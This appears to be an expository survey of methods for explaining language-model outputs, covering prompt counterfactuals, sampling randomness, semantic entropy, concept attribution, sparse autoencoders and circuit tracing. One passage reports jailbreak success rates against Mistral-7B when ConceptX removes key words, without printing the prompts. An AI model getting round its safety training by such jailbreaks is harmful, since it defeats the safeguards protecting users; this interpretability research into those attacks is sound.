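- Earlier methods treated the input as an unordered set of features, but text has order and structure. They let the user choose the units, which can be words, sentences or whole documents.
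- There are many ways to remove or replace a unit, and many combinations to search. They mask units with underscores and leave room for other replacements.
- The same prompt can produce different outputs. They run each version of the prompt several times and compare a summary of the scores, such as the average.

Their introductory example gives GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times and uses a classifier to score the sentiment of each story. Most stories were negative but some were positive, so we can't say that removing "horrible" turns a negative story into a positive one. Removing it does move the average score from below zero to above zero, so "horrible" explains the negative average. GPT-2 still wrote a good number of negative stories without the word. Someone who instead required very negative stories to be rare might have got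 a different explanation, or none.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the original prompt several times and computes the score. If the score does not exceed the threshold, there is nothing to explain and it stops.
2. It masks each unit in turn, runs each masked prompt equally often, and records the scores.
3. It reports every unit whose masking brings the score below the threshold, starting with the lowest score.
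4. It tries combinations of the remaining units, smallest first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found.
5. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

Goethals and colleagues ran it on two small models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion, in three case studies:

| | Political leaning | Toxicity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | News headlines | Unfinished sentences | Openings of stories |
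| Units | Words | Words | Sentences |
| Runs per version | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Score | Share of right-leaning articles | Share of toxic outputs | Average negativity |
| Threshold | 5 in 10 | 5 in 100 | 0 |
| Average units per explanation | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 2.2 |

In the political case study, the models continued each headline as a news article. Goethals and colleagues chose to explain right-leaning articles, but note that left-leaning ones would have worked as well. Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate, each model wrote a right-leaning article in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced OLMo's count to 0, and masking "RFK" reduced LLaMA's to 3.

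They then took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to how common they were, and picked 100 new headlines containing the most of these words. OLMo continued these headlines with right-leaning articles 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. When they replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the figure fell to 31.4%.

Because the headlines were new, this is good evidence that the words matter. A control in which synonyms replaced other words would have made it stronger. The sentiment case study had a control of this kind, and it accounted for most of the improvement. The original prompts had an average negativity of 0.39. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered it to 0.28, but paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31. (Nearly a third of the random choices also appeared in an explanation,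 which narrows the gap.)

Toxic outputs were rare, at 0.6% of OLMo's runs, so the researchers looked at the prompts, out of 1,000, that produced them most often. One was an unfinished sentence about a Florida teacher's suspension, ending in "for forcing a". OLMo's continuation was toxic in 24 of 100 runs and LLaMA's in none. Masking the word "for" reduced OLMo's count to 0. The researchers also had another model write new prompts around five words from the explanations. These led to toxic outputs 3.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for prompts built around random words from the most toxic prompts. With 100 samples of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

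The method finds nothing if a model behaves a certain way whatever the prompt. For example, if a model gives right-leaning answers on every topic, masking parts of the prompt won't change that, which at least suggests that the cause lies in the model and not in the wording.

### How many runs are enough?

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a rate. Suppose a model continues a headline with a right-leaning article 60% of the time, and masking a certain word makes no difference at all. The masked prompt still falls below the threshold of 5 in 10 if it happens to produce four or fewer right-leaning articles. The probability of this is

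$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{10-k}\approx 0.17$$

A word with no influence therefore passes as an explanation about one time in six. The published results also include words with a score of exactly 5, although the algorithm requires a score below 5. If a score of 5 counts, the probability rises to 37%.

The search makes this worse because it tests every word. If the headline has ten words and none of them matters, the probability that at least one scores below 5 is $1-0.834^{10}$, or about 84%. The algorithm also lists the lowest scores first, so words that scored low by chance appear at the top. With 100 runs and a threshold of 50, the probability for a single word drops to about 2%, but the ten-word headline then requires 1,100 generated articles instead of 110. Even 100 runs can be too few when the true rate is close to a low threshold. In the toxicity case study, a prompt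 with a true rate of 6% would fall below 5 in 100 about 28% of the time without any change to the prompt.

Some of the reported effects are too large to be chance. For a headline about Israel urging Palestinians to leave Rafah, replacing the word "in" with an underscore cut LLaMA's right-leaning articles from 8 in 10 to none. Even if the true rate were only 60%, getting none in ten would happen about once in 10,000 attempts. But it is hard to believe that "in" determines an article's political leaning. Perhaps the underscore changed what kind of text the model wrote.

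In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) protect against chance with more runs and a wide margin. Their system, CHIVE, uses one AI model to look for odd behaviour in another and to edit the prompt until it finds a likely cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a program with a random-number function. In 26 of 30 responses, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma 3 made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

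An edit counts as changing the behaviour only if it moves the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moves the rate by at most 15. Edits in between count as neither. If an edit has no effect, the chance that two batches of 30 answers will differ by at least 50 points is less than one in a thousand. But the rule cannot confirm an influence of 30 points, which a tenant or a job applicant might well care about.

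### Keeping the random draws the same

One can learn little from rates about the single answer that the tenant received. To find out what that run would have produced from a different text, one has to reuse its random draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) developed a way to do this in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. In their illustration, a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the model continues with fresh draws, it writes an unrelated sentence thanking the user for asking. With the original draws, it adds that purple is the colour of lavender.

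Restarting the computer's random number generator from the same seed is not enough, because the altered text may have a different number of tokens and the draws would then fall on different steps. Chatzi and colleagues instead record the state of the generator at every step and restore it. They also choose each token by a rule, known as Gumbel-max, that separates the luck from the model's preferences:

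$$t=\underset{v\in V}{\arg\max}\,\bigl(\log p_v+u_v\bigr)$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$, and $u_v$ is a random number drawn separately for each token in the vocabulary $V$ from a fixed Gumbel distribution. The model outputs the token with the highest total. With this distribution, each token $v$ is chosen with probability exactly $p_v$, so the rule does not change how often the model produces any given text. But it lets an analyst change the probabilities while keeping the same random numbers.

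In the tenant's case, suppose that the lease clause about normal wear is in the prompt and that the draws are as follows:

| Token | Draw | Probability with the clause | Total | Probability without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.2 | 0.70 | −0.16 | 0.35 | −0.85 |
| "It" | 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.61 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| "Yes" | 0.5 | 0.04 | −2.72 | 0.25 | −0.89 |

The answer begins with "No" if the clause is there and with "It" if the clause is missing, so in this run the clause changed the first word. If the draw for "No" had been 1.5, the answer would have begun with "No" either way.

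Gumbel-max has a property called *counterfactual stability*, which means that another token can replace the original one only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. Suppose token A had a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the model picked A. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the model must pick A again, whereas a fresh draw would pick B 30% of the time.

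Chatzi and colleagues had a version of Llama 3 write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends in tears because she has lost her crew and her family. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With new random draws, the story soon diverged from the original. With the original draws, it matched for longer, but ended happily, with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Other trivial edits, such as renaming the ship, also changed the story.

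"She was unhappy because her name was Lyra" may be true of that run, but hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation. A small shift in the probabilities changed one token, and the rest of the story followed from it. Karvonen and colleagues try to filter cases like this out of their test data, such as a heroine whose name changes from Sarah to Anna after a minor rewording, because they don't expect anyone to be able to predict them. The stored draws are also tied to positions in the answer, so once the altered answer gains or loses a token, every later draw applies to a different point in the text, and the two runs no longer share the same randomness in a useful sense.

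Reusing the random draws helps more when comparing many pairs of outputs. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 generate fictional census records, then changed each person's sex while keeping the draws the same. Men and women in the original records had the same median income, but most of the men would have had the same or a lower income had they been women, and most of the women the same or a higher income had they been men. Fresh draws would give the same average effect over many runs, but reusing them usually removes much of the noise, so fewer runs are needed.

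### Is there a fact about what that run would have said?

According to Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, the original answer tells us nothing about how the model would have responded to another prompt. To find out, one can simply run the other prompt. Beckers calls this the *simple semantics*:

$$P^*(y^*\mid x,y,x^*)=P(y^*\mid x^*)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the actual prompt and answer, and $x^*$ is the other prompt. The left side is the probability that the answer would have been $y^*$, given what actually happened. The right side is the ordinary probability of $y^*$ in a new run, and the actual answer $y$ does not appear in it.

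One argument for this view is that a model's probabilities do not determine what would have happened in a particular run if the prompt had been different. In a simplified version of an example from Beckers, a model answers "Yes" half the time to each of two prompts. One sampler might choose "Yes" for both prompts whenever its random number is below 0.5. Another might choose "Yes" for one prompt when the number is below 0.5 and for the other when it is above. Both samplers produce the right frequencies. But if the model answered "Yes" to one prompt, the first sampler implies that it would also have answered "Yes" to the other, while the second implies that it would not have.

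Gumbel-max is just one such sampler, and a commercial chatbot may use a different one. Even with the chatbot's actual sampler, what it would have said could depend on the day, because some samplers take their random numbers from the computer's clock. Beckers concludes that a language model is best understood as truly random, regardless of how it is implemented.

Gumbel-max also has side effects that stability does not require. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model picks the middle one. Under another prompt, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A fresh draw would pick the last word with probability 0.6, but Gumbel-max raises this to 0.65.

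Beckers also objects to preferring stability in explanations, because a rule that favours the original answer makes it harder to find small edits that change the answer a lot.

The argument about samplers is convincing, but the one about explanations is less so. Beckers describes a model that picks one of 1,000 values with equal probability, whatever the prompt. Stability implies that another prompt would have led to the same value. The simple semantics implies that it would almost certainly have led to a different one. This second claim is true, but it would mislead anyone who wants to know whether the prompt mattered, because the prompt has no influence in this model. The mistake is comparing an old answer with a fresh draw. Goethals and colleagues avoid it by comparing fresh runs of one prompt with fresh runs of the other.

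Beckers also offers a way to favor some answers without changing the sampler. A *selection function* $S$ specifies which answers to consider, and the probability becomes $P(y^*\mid x^*,\,y^*\in S)$. If $S$ contains every answer, this gives the simple semantics. If $S$ contains only the stable ones, it gives counterfactual stability without Gumbel-max. For explanations, Beckers suggests considering only answers that differ greatly from the original, relative to the change in the prompt, and that are at least as probable under the new prompt as the original was under the old one. This restriction needs only the model's probabilities or enough samples, so it could work on a commercial chatbot, but Beckers leaves it to future work. It would not help with the 1,000 values, because each is exactly as probable as the one that came up.

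The tenant's "Yes" had a 4% probability, so it was mostly luck. An honest explanation would report how often the prompt leads to a "Yes" and what would change that.

### When do two answers count as the same?

Measuring how often a chatbot gives an answer requires deciding which responses count as the same answer. "No, scuffs are normal wear" and "The landlord can't charge you for scuffs" share few words but give the tenant the same advice. Ready-made classifiers can sort responses by toxicity or sentiment, but there probably isn't one for advice about deposits.

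Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Scuffs and faded paint are normal wear" entails "Scuffs are normal wear", but not the other way round, so they go into separate groups. A language model judges entailment, taking each answer together with the question. "Paris" entails nothing by itself, but as a reply to a question about the capital of France it means the same as a full sentence. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none match.

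*Semantic entropy* then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x)$$

Here $P(c\mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$ or, if the probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers that fall into it. If ten answers split 7 to 3, the entropy is $-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.3\ln 0.3)\approx 0.61$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings and 2.30 if they have ten different meanings. The entropy does not indicate which group is right.

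Grouping answers by meaning could also replace the classifier in a prompt-counterfactual explanation. Suppose that with the lease clause in the prompt, seven of ten answers advise the tenant that the landlord may not deduct anything, and without it, only two of ten do. This suggests that the clause influences the answer, but two batches from the same prompt would differ this much about 7% of the time.

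Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that another run may well give a different one. They measured how often a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, computed from ten answers per question, averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording.

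Grouping answers by entailment can be too strict. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software put them into different groups and flagged a confabulation. Long answers are even harder to group, because two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and mention different ones. For long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into individual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

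### Unseen meanings and consistent mistakes

Ten answers will often miss some of the meanings that a model could produce, which makes the entropy too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a remedy from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen only once. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups, and $f_1$ of the groups contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is

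$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

If ten answers express four meanings and split 6, 2, 1 and 1, the formula estimates that there are five meanings in total. If they split 7 and 3, no meaning appears only once, so the formula makes no correction. McCabe and colleagues combine this estimate with a second one, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They compared the results from ten answers with the entropy from 100. On biomedical questions, the correction reduced the average squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model.

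Counting answers more carefully does not help if a model repeats the same mistake. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama model produced identical text in all ten runs for about 12% of its false answers on a reading test. The entropy of these false answers is zero, so they look as certain as correct answers.

The problem may be larger in newer models. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on seven sets of questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It scored between 0.48 and 0.62, close to chance. In each set, between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced false answers had all their answers in one group.

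Part of this may be because they grouped answers by comparing embeddings instead of testing entailment, and two financial summaries with different figures can have very similar embeddings. On the financial summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49, while a version that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups scored 0.75, so the answers must have differed in ways that the grouping missed. On the reading test, though, the same change raised the score only from 0.48 to 0.55. A score based on the model's uncertainty about individual tokens reached 0.75 there, so some information about errors remains even when the meanings agree.

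Consistent mistakes are a serious problem for an error detector, but they are easier to explain. If a chatbot gives the same wrong answer in ten runs out of ten, chance probably played little part. If changing the prompt then produces a different answer in most runs, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

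## Can explanations be stated in concepts instead of words?

A lawyer could tell the tenant not to pay for the floor because the scuffs count as normal wear. An attribution can only point to words such as "scuffed" and "floor". The lawyer's explanation uses a *concept*, a property of a text that a person can name, such as its topic, its tone or whether it contains a negation. "Normal wear" also covers faded paint and thin carpet, so the tenant also learns what to expect in other cases.

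### Who draws up the list

The simplest approach is for people to name the concepts. Gat and colleagues could measure the effect of service on a restaurant's rating because they had chosen service as a concept. Anyone can understand such a list, but it may lack the concept that the model uses. For example, few people would list snow as a property of huskies or wolves, but a classifier can use snow in the background to tell them apart.

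Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, define concepts without a list. For them, a concept is a *latent variable*, a hidden quantity with a fixed set of possible values that helps determine what a text says. Tense is one such variable, with values such as past and present, and topic and sentiment are others. If $z$ stands for the values of all the concepts together, $x$ for the text so far and $y$ for the next token, then

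$$p(x,y)=\sum_{z}p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)\,p(z)$$

On this picture, the concepts come first, and both the existing text and its continuation follow from them.

Liu and colleagues use this definition to work out how concepts should appear inside a language model. An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one layer and one token. They prove that the activation $f(x)$ from which the model predicts the next token is approximately a weighted mixture of log-probabilities:

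$$f(x)\approx A\,\bigl[\log p(z_1\mid x);\,\dots;\,\log p(z_\ell\mid x)\bigr]+b$$

Here $z_1,\dots,z_\ell$ are the separate concepts, $A$ is a fixed table of weights and $b$ is a constant. If a text is 90% likely to be in the past tense and 10% likely to be in the present, tense contributes −0.11 and −2.30 to the mixture.

The proof requires that the tokens be varied enough, that the text leave almost no doubt about its concepts, and that the probabilities of the concepts depend little on which token comes next. The second condition is doubtful for a message like "Lovely, another scuffed floor" if a reader could miss the irony. The theorem also doesn't show that people could name the hidden variables. Liu and colleagues make that part of the definition, but the proof would work equally well for variables that nobody has a word for.

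### Content words as concepts

Some methods look for concepts in the prompt itself, so they need no access to activations. ConceptX, which Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025) present in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, treats the content words of a prompt as its concepts:

1. It keeps words such as nouns, verbs and adverbs, and sets aside function words such as "the" and "is".
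2. It looks up each remaining word in ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge with over 8 million nodes and 21 million links. The more links a word has, the richer in meaning ConceptX takes it to be. It can drop the words with the fewest links, but usually keeps them all.
3. It draws random selections of these words and takes the unselected ones out of the prompt. One version deletes them, another uses neutral substitutes suggested by GPT-4o mini, and a third uses antonyms.
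4. It runs the model on each altered prompt and compares the response with a target text. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent.

The similarity for a selection $S$ is

$$v(S)=\cos\bigl(\mathrm{Emb}(f(S)),\,\mathrm{Emb}(t)\bigr)$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's response, $t$ is the target and $\mathrm{Emb}$ turns a text into an embedding. The target can be the original response, a reference text or a single *aspect* such as "harmful". With the aspect "woman", the scores show which words in the prompt move the response toward that idea.

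Amara and colleagues tested this on 240 instructions that tend to produce stereotyped answers, each ending in "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in over half of the cases for each of the three models. TokenSHAP, which scores every token by deleting tokens in random combinations, did so in under 10%. Part of the difference arises because ConceptX ranks only content words, so its list is shorter. If 5 of a prompt's 12 words are content words, a random ranking of the content words puts the gender word in the top two 40% of the time, compared with 17% for a random ranking of all the words.

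They also deleted the top-scoring word from sentences in film reviews and measured how much the probability of the original sentiment changed. In another experiment, they deleted the top-scoring word from *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Without any deletion, 46.3% of the jailbreaks succeeded against Mistral-7B.

| How the word was chosen | Sentiment change, Gemma 3 | Sentiment change, Mistral | Jailbreaks that still succeeded |
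|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.132 | 0.133 | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 0.333 | 0.236 | 31.2% |
| ConceptX with deletion | 0.281 | 0.247 | 24.2% |
| ConceptX with neutral substitutes | 0.252 | 0.253 | 28.1% |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | 0.417 | 0.417 | 23.3% |

ConceptX did well on jailbreaks, but asking GPT-4o mini for the responsible word did slightly better there and much better on sentiment. The sentiment figures are also weak evidence of faithfulness. A separate classifier judged the edited sentences, so the figures show that the deleted word carried sentiment but not that Gemma or Mistral had relied on it.

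Amara and colleagues suggest that TokenSHAP did better on Gemma because that model depends more on words such as "not", "no" and "without", which they acknowledge ConceptX may miss. In "not good", ConceptX can give a score to "good" but not to "not", although negation is as much a concept as praise.

A content word is also not a concept. A high score for "scuffed", like the score for "Socrates", does not show which property of the word mattered. The word's number of links in ConceptNet doesn't show this either, because it describes the word's place in general knowledge, not how the model used it. ConceptX's real advance is its explanation target, which lets a user ask about one aspect of an answer instead of the whole.

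### Sentences as concepts

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) treats each sentence as a concept because a sentence is the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. The paper appeals to Frege's principle that words have meaning only within a sentence.

Their method, ESCI, uses two small networks in place of repeated runs of the chatbot. The first is a surrogate that reads sentences from a prompt and an answer and outputs an *energy*, a number that is low if they belong together. It learns from real pairs and mismatched ones, such as part of one prompt with part of the answer to another. The second network, the interpreter, picks the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen part of the answer. Its training minimizes

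$$E(x_S,y_T)-E(x_R,y_T)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $y_T$ is the chosen part of the answer, $x_S$ contains the selected prompt sentences, $x_R$ contains the rest, and $m$ lists the weights that the interpreter gives to the prompt sentences. The selected sentences should fit the answer and the rest should not, while the last term keeps the selection small.

Training the interpreter takes about 20,000 queries to the chatbot, and explaining a prompt then takes none. The paper's version of LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer in total when explaining more than 20 prompts.

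To test faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model once with only the picked facts and once with only the others, and measured how strongly each new text entailed the original sentence. The difference between the two results should be large:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.250 |
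| Matching words in the facts and the answer | 0.060 | 0.180 |
| The model's own ranking | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI does better than the models' own rankings, but on this measure it does so only for Llama. When they measured the probability of the original sentence, simple word matching did far better than ESCI, scoring 0.725 for both models compared with ESCI's 0.124 and 0.204.

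A more basic problem is that the surrogate mainly learns which prompts and answers go together, so it may select a sentence on the right topic even if the chatbot did not use it. One user wrote "fuel octane." and then asked what would happen if they put a certain fuel in their Nissan. The chatbot recommended regular gas. ESCI gave the opening fragment 0.88 and the question 0.12, while two language models that scored the same sentences gave the fragment 0 and the question 0.70. No one knows which scores are right, but "fuel octane" is a topic and not a complete thought, so it does not fit the definition of a sentence that justified using sentences as the unit.

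Some sentences express roughly one concept. For example, "Explain like I'm five", which appears in many of the test prompts, is a request about style. But "Can my landlord keep part of the deposit over a scuffed floor?" combines a legal right, a sum of money and a kind of damage, and a single score for the sentence cannot separate them. Sentences are useful for tracing an answer to its sources, as ContextCite does, but calling them concepts adds little to the explanation.

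### Describing a whole label

*Label Forensics* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is how to find out what a classifier's labels mean. Many text classifiers online have no documentation and return only "0" or "1". The method describes in words everything that gets a given label, so the explanation is global.

It starts with words from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. A language model writes a sentence around each word, and the classifier labels the sentences. For a sentence $s$, the method then measures how far the meaning can drift before the label changes. It turns $s$ into an embedding, adds random noise $\delta$ and turns the result back into a sentence. The sentence's *radius* is the largest amount of noise at which the label survives often enough:

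$$\alpha(s,\eta)=\sup\Bigl\{\alpha:\;P_{\delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\alpha^2I)}\bigl[M(\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(s)+\delta))=M(s)\bigr]\ge\eta\Bigr\}$$

$M$ is the classifier, $\mathrm{Enc}$ and $\mathrm{Dec}$ convert between sentences and embeddings, and $\eta$ is the required share, for example 70%. The method favours sentences with a large radius that are typical of their label and unlike those of other labels. A language model generates short descriptions of the selected sentences, and another model measures the share of these sentences that entail each description.

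Across five classifiers, new sentences sampled in this way received the intended label 92% of the time. This shows that the examples are right, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are. The descriptions were good for an emotion classifier, where the label for joy became "joy, cheerfulness". For a spam filter, the label for legitimate messages became "brightness, cleanliness". For a jailbreak detector, the label for jailbreaks became "fulfillment, prerequisites", which doesn't tell a reader what the detector does.

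Du and colleagues also examined an undocumented classifier from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Sentences labelled 0 were critical, such as one about a company policy that was "quite nasty to employees", and sentences labelled 1 were favourable, so the researchers concluded that the labels stand for negative and positive sentiment. To check this, they compared the sentences with those from classifiers whose labels they knew. Label 1 was closest to "very positive" (0.32), but "anger" was almost as close (0.28). The example sentences are more convincing than this comparison, so it would help an investigator to read them along with any description.

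### Finding concepts inside the model

A chatbot may use a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and methods that examine only the text cannot find it. The obvious place to look is the chatbot's activations, but these are hard to interpret because language models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, which is called *superposition*.

A model could use two numbers to represent three concepts as directions, for example tenancy as (1, 0), money as (−0.5, 0.87) and complaint as (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (2, 0) would represent tenancy with a strength of 2. The first number is nonzero for all three concepts and the second for two of them, so neither number has a meaning of its own. The scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once. If all three are active with a strength of 1, they cancel out to (0, 0).

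A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover such directions, which researchers call *features*. It describes each activation with a few features from a long list:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W(\phi(x)-b_d)+b_e\bigr)_i\qquad\qquad\hat\phi(x)=b_d+\sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activation, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and the directions so that the reconstruction $\hat\phi(x)$ is close to $\phi(x)$ while few features are active. In the example, if the rows of $W$ are the three directions and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are zero, the activation (2, 0) gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, so the reconstruction is twice the tenancy direction, which equals the original activation.

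The list can be very long. Zhang and Wang examined SAEs with as many as 131,072 features for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers each.

Liu and colleagues' theorem suggests a different design from an SAE's. Recovering the concepts means undoing the mixture, and there are many ways to do that, just as many pairs of numbers add up to 10. Like an SAE, their method chooses a solution in which few concepts are active. But a log-probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present, so they require most of the probabilities, rather than their logarithms, to be near zero. They also leave out ReLU.

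They tested both designs on 27 counterfactual pairs that differ in a single concept, using models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Their features correlated with reference values for the concepts at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAE features. The reference values come from a classifier that they justify with the same theorem, which may favor their method. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, their features often did better than SAE features, but the differences were not statistically significant.

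### Putting features into words

The features of an SAE are numbered but have no names. To name a feature, researchers usually give a language model passages in which the feature is strongly active and have it write a description. A second language model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be in other passages.

This test can be too easy. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, and to only 0.01% of all tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has a 99% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, a judge given the label "mentions of Socrates" can predict that the feature is never active and get a perfect score, even though the label covers only half of what the feature responds to.

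Their alternative, called DAME, shows the judge three passages in which the feature's activity is low, medium and high. The judge must order them by activity using only the description. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They tested DAME on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that swapped high and medium activity. DAME rated the correct description higher for all 80, while a common method that predicts activity on a scale did so for 67. Methods that ask only whether the feature is active did so for at most 22, as expected, because the swap doesn't affect when a feature is active.

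Even a good label describes only the texts that activate a feature. Researchers have to change the feature to find out how it affects the answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known experiment of this kind gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". Attribution to the prompt could not have revealed the Texas step, because the word "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

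They then weakened the Texas features and put California features in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is a counterfactual explanation in terms of a concept, because it shows that the model would have named a different capital if it had represented California instead of Texas. The experiment also avoids some of the problems with editing text, since the prompt still contains the word "Dallas" and no edit can make it ungrammatical.

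To find such a path, however, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first had to build a simplified copy of the model, which *Circuit Tracing* calls a *replacement model*. It substitutes a *cross-layer transcoder* for the multi-layer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of reconstructing an activation, it predicts what these parts would output in the same layer and all later ones. The replacement model is used to produce a graph of how features influence one another and the answer.

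According to Knowledge Atlas's summary of *Circuit Tracing*, even the largest replacement model had the same most probable next token as the original for only half of the prompts. As Goodfire explains in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, researchers therefore explain a particular answer with a *local* replacement model, which adds corrections for the transcoder's errors. Its output then matches the original's, but researchers have no labels for the corrections, so part of the computation remains unexplained.

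A replacement can also produce the right answer through different steps from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small logical model whose workings are known. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, and training it to use few features encouraged this. In the Dallas case, a transcoder with this error might show Dallas leading directly to Austin even if the model had first worked out the state.

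The California experiment guards against this because the researchers changed the features in Claude itself. The result is strong evidence that the Texas features affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on them alone. A few well-chosen prompts also can't show how often the method works. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since built versions for open models, including small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, so others can now repeat such tests.

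Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, report the larger numbers, using a different method. They wrote 2,400 prompts that each require an unstated concept of several tokens. One prompt describes an object whose gravity traps light and asks for the name of its boundary, so the model should represent the concept "black hole" before it answers "event horizon". They start with existing tools that translate an activation into single tokens, such as "black". They then have the model complete these fragments into candidate concepts, and compare each candidate's representation with the activation.

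The expected concept was among the ten best matches for 37% or 55% of the prompts, depending on the single-token tool used as the starting point. An older method with a fixed list of concepts reached 22%. Its list had 38,400 entries but contained only a quarter of the expected concepts.

They also swapped concepts, as in the Dallas experiment. They counted a swap as successful when the answer that fits the new concept entered the model's ten most probable tokens and the old answer left them. Swaps succeeded in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model, compared with under 2% for random directions. The concepts therefore influence the answers, but most swaps failed in four of the five models. These failures are hard to interpret because the model may not have used the expected concept before the swap.

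The same tool found a difference between two puzzles, one consistent and one self-contradictory, to which a small Llama model gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest". For the second puzzle, the best match was "contradiction between the statements". The answer did not mention this contradiction, which a user would surely want to know about. *Natural language autoencoders* go further by having a model write the whole description of the activations as free text.

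### What a good set of features would look like

A single well-labelled feature is of limited use if the rest of the list is unreliable. Zhang and Wang set out five criteria for the whole set:

| Criterion | Requirement | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Each concept has one feature | Several features share the credit for one concept |
| Completeness | Every concept has a feature | The explanation leaves out a concept that mattered |
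| Monosemanticity | Each feature stands for one concept | A score could refer to Socrates or to Los Angeles |
| No dead units | Every feature is active on some inputs | Part of the list is useless |
| Sparsity | Few features are active on any one input | The explanation has a thousand entries |

The first four require concepts and features to match one to one. The fifth is about readers, who could not make sense of a thousand scores even if each had a clear meaning.

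Researchers usually check such properties by averaging over all features, which treats a feature that is hardly ever active like one that is active constantly. Zhang and Wang instead group features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the total activity:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_{j}|f_j(x)|}$$

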